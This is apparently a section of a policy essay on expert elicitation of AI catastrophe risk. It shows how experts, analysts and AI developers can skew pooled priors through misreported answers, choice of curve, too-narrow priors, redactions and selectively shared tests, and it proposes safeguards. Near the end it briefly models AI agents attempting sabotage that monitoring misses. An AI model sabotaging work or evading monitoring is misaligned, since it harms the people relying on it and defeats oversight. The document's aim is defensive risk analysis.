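Experts who score badly get no weight in Cooke's classical model, but their answers can still change the result. In the example with Ann, Ben and Carl, Carl had no weight and the pooled mean was 1 in 440 per model-year. Suppose Carl raises his 95% quantile from 1 in 100,000 to one catastrophe per model-year. His answers still help set the intrinsic range, so its top would rise from 1 in 32 to about 5 per model-year. The analyst would then spread the top 5% of Ann's and Ben's probability over much higher rates, and the pooled mean would rise to 1 in 24. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the upper limit of the range before the experts answer.

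### Why a good seed score does not guarantee an honest answer

Goossens and Cooke describe the classical model's score as strictly proper "in the long run" and conclude that the weighting gives experts no reason to misstate their views. This claim has two weaknesses, one of them minor.

A minor weakness is that panels usually answer only about ten seed questions. An expert whose beliefs are accurate and follow a bell curve, and whose information score is 1.0, could present 85% ranges as 90% ranges. This would lower their average statistical accuracy by about 7.5% but raise their information score by about 12%, so their expected score would rise by about 3%. For an expert with a more typical information score of 1.5, the gain disappears. Slightly misreporting beliefs on the seed questions therefore brings little or no benefit.

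The more serious weakness is that the score covers only questions that somebody will check. An expert can earn weight by answering the seed questions honestly, then misstate her beliefs on the target question, whose answer may never be known. Suppose Ann works for a developer and gives Carl's original quantiles on the target question instead of her own. Her score and her 58.3% weight stay the same, but the pooled median falls from 1 in 3,800 to 1 in 190,000, and the mean from 1 in 440 to 1 in 780. Even a catastrophe the next year would not prove that she had misstated her beliefs, because she had left some probability for higher rates.

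In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke says that gaming the system is theoretically possible but "would be easy to spot". He recalls only one expert whose answers he and his colleagues suspected were shaped by business interests. That is reassuring about crude attempts, but analysts could not detect Ann's false answer from the answer alone, because it is identical to Carl's sincere one. A single suspected case could mean that gaming is rare or that analysts seldom notice it.

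Cooke has a standard reply to people who doubt that performance on seed questions is any guide to performance on target questions. He asks whether they would give equal weight to an accurate expert and a massively overconfident one. Most people would not, which is a good reason to test for competence, but it doesn't show that a competent expert will be honest when there is no penalty for a false answer.

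### What the analyst can choose

The analyst can change a prior after the experts have finished. Ann's real quantiles were 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. No gamma distribution fits all three, so the analyst has to choose two to fit.

| Quantiles fitted | α | Mean rate | First catastrophe multiplies the mean by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 0.52 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.9 |
| 50% and 95% | 0.16 | 1 in 550 | 7.2 |

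Both curves match two of Ann's three answers, yet one mean is more than eight times the other. The first curve puts her 95% quantile at about 1 in 1,200, but she said 1 in 100. A regulator who sees only the finished curve would not know that the analyst had discarded her view of the worst case. Brothers advised the NRC's analysts to try several kinds of curve, including gamma and lognormal, which would partly reveal how much the results depend on that choice. *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* showed that the choice of curve also helped to produce the reassuring core-melt figures cited to Congress in 1979. With panels of language models, an analyst could rerun the panel until it gave the answer they wanted.

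An analyst can also protect a developer by making the prior too narrow, for example by treating the margin of error on the panel's average as the experts' uncertainty about the rate. This table compares three gamma priors after 20 years.

| | Wide: Gamma(0.1, 10) | Narrow: Gamma(100, 10,000) | Inflated: Gamma(100, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Mean after no catastrophe | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
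| Mean after one | 1 in 27 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 10 |
| Mean after two | 1 in 14 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 10 |

The wide and narrow priors have the same mean, so they would look identical in a headline. Under the wide prior, with a β of 10, one catastrophe makes the estimate 11 times what it would otherwise be, but under the narrow prior, with a β of 10,000, it makes the estimate only 1% higher. With the narrow prior, the developer could have a catastrophe and truthfully announce that the official estimate of the risk had barely changed. But using that prior is equivalent to claiming that the experts have already seen 100 catastrophes in 10,000 years, which is absurd for an event that nobody has ever observed.

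The inflated prior does the opposite, and might suit a campaign group or an established company that wants expensive rules for its new competitors. This prior gives fifty years without a catastrophe a probability of less than 1%, yet such a record would lower its mean only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10.5. An expert can get the same effect without a formula by saying that AI systems will behave well until they are powerful enough to do great harm. That may be true, and if so, a clean record is poor evidence of safety. Experts who believe it should still say what would lower their estimate, such as particular results from tests of the systems' internal workings.

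A developer that expects a clean record, or controls the reports, would do better with the wide prior than the narrow one, because the estimated risk under the wide prior falls to a third of its starting value after 20 years without a report. The developer would prefer the narrow prior only after an accident, so a request to refit the prior after an incident deserves particular suspicion.

### What the developer can withhold

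Experts can judge only the evidence they see, and developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to the report, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when they depended on redacted evidence.

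Anthropic had also been more open than it needed to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented" and credits the company for allowing the study, while wishing for fewer redactions. A developer that refused any study would have nothing to redact, so regulators who criticise only visible redactions could end up rewarding companies that share nothing.

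A summary can mislead experts as much as a redaction can. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. An expert who had read only the public version would have had little reason to give any probability to values above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed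 the company's early-warning threshold.

A UK House of Commons committee then asked for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish information does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

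Developers can also bias a panel by choosing which test results to share. Suppose a safe model passes 90% of its safety tests and a dangerous one passes 50%. The panel initially thinks the two equally likely, and the developer shows it five passes. If those were the only tests, the probability that the model is safe would rise to 95%. But if the developer ran 20 tests and picked five passes to share, the probability should stay at about 50%, because even a dangerous model would pass at least five of 20 tests more than 99% of the time. The panel needs to know how many tests the developer ran, even if it cannot see all the results.

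### Safeguards and their costs

No safeguard stops every attack, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Attack it makes harder | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | Choosing a definition, curve or pooling rule for its result | Genuine mistakes become harder to correct |
| Secret, balanced seeds | Looking up answers, or picking questions that favour one side | Organisers must write many more questions |
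| Disclosed interests | Hiding a financial or professional stake | Disclosure does not make an answer honest |
| Published individual distributions | Moving the pool with one extreme answer | Employers can put pressure on their staff |
| Rival priors | Packing the panel, or forcing a compromise | Each side can quote the prior it prefers |
| Posteriors for zero, one and two incidents, published beforehand | Making the prior too narrow or too high to respond to evidence | Real incidents may not fit the table |
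| Repeat elicitation by a second panel | Choosing people for their views | The cost roughly doubles, and experts are scarce |

**Rules fixed in advance** are the easiest safeguard to apply. Goossens and Cooke want everyone with a stake to accept the method before the experts answer. Anyone who later rejects the result must explain what was wrong with the method and why they agreed to it. The rules should cover the details that this section has shown can be gamed, including the limits of the range, the quantiles to fit and whom the organisers will contact about odd answers. If the rules turn out to contain a real mistake, the organisers can correct it and publish the results under both the old and new rules. In the interview, Cooke adds that the software should let other people vary any arbitrary choice the analyst makes, to see how much it matters.

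Experts should not be able to look up the answers to **seed questions** or know them from inside information. Goossens and Cooke warn against seeds based on an experiment whose results an expert has seen, and an AI developer's employees may know many unpublished test results. To keep the questions balanced, each side could write 30 and an outsider could draw 15 at random.

Mixing seeds with target questions at random also makes shading riskier. Hanea and Nane note that experts will recognise some seeds about past events but may not recognise seeds that are predictions. Experts would always recognise a question about the rate of catastrophe as a target, but not questions about the steps towards one. Suppose the panel estimates how often agents attempt sabotage, how often monitoring misses it and how often the damage spreads. If the organisers will later check two of those answers, an expert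 who shades either of them risks being given less weight, and can safely distort only the unchecked one.

**Disclosure** is useful mainly because readers can then recalculate the pooled prior without the experts who have a particular interest. Hanea and Nane mention consent forms on which experts declare conflicts of interest. Goossens and Cooke argue that removing everyone with a stake would not work, because all experts have "jobs, mortgages and professional reputations" and disinterested experts would disagree anyway. In AI, it would also remove many of the people who know the systems best.

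Recusal is another common remedy for conflicts of interest. When Matt Clifford, the chair of the UK research agency ARIA, was about to take a job at Anthropic, officials agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, reports that Clifford resigned four days after the job became public, saying he did not want it to distract from the agency's work. A panel member whose employer has a stake in the estimate cannot stay out of only the affected decisions, because the panel's main question is the one that affects the employer. The organisers could instead let such experts present evidence and answer questions, but leave their estimates out of the pool.

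Publishing each expert's distribution would expose both pooling attacks, since anyone could compare the results of pooling by arithmetic mean, geometric mean and median. The organisers can protect employees by replacing names with code numbers and giving only a broad type of employer. On a panel of ten, however, colleagues may still guess who gave which answer.

Keeping rival priors separate reduces the incentive to pack the panel, because it preserves a minority view however few panelists hold it. If the regulator later combines the priors, people will argue about the weights instead, so the regulator should fix those in advance too.

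**A table of posteriors** is a good test of whether the experts accept their own prior. Few people would approve the narrow prior after seeing that two catastrophes in 20 years would move it only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 98. The regulator can also write down what it would do in each case before anyone knows which companies would be affected. For example, it might suspend a type of model after one catastrophe. An unexpected kind of incident would still require a new elicitation.

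A second panel is most informative if somebody else chooses it. If a regulator and a parliamentary committee each appoint a panel, any difference between the panels' priors includes the effect of who chose the experts. Randomly dividing one list of experts into two panels would show only how much the result varies by chance. Goossens and Cooke report that past studies took between one person-month and one person-year, which is a reasonable amount of work for a decision about a major technology. But two panels that rely on the same developer's summary could agree and both be wrong. The same problem remains when one group writes the scenarios and another estimates their frequency.

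Withheld evidence therefore needs its own safeguard. The regulator could let the panel read the evidence in confidence and ask for distributions both before and after reading it. Publishing both sets would show how much the hidden evidence matters without revealing it. The panel should also be free to say what it could not see, as METR was in its November assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the earlier review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. If a developer refuses access, the regulator can publish the prior based on public evidence and state that the developer withheld the rest.
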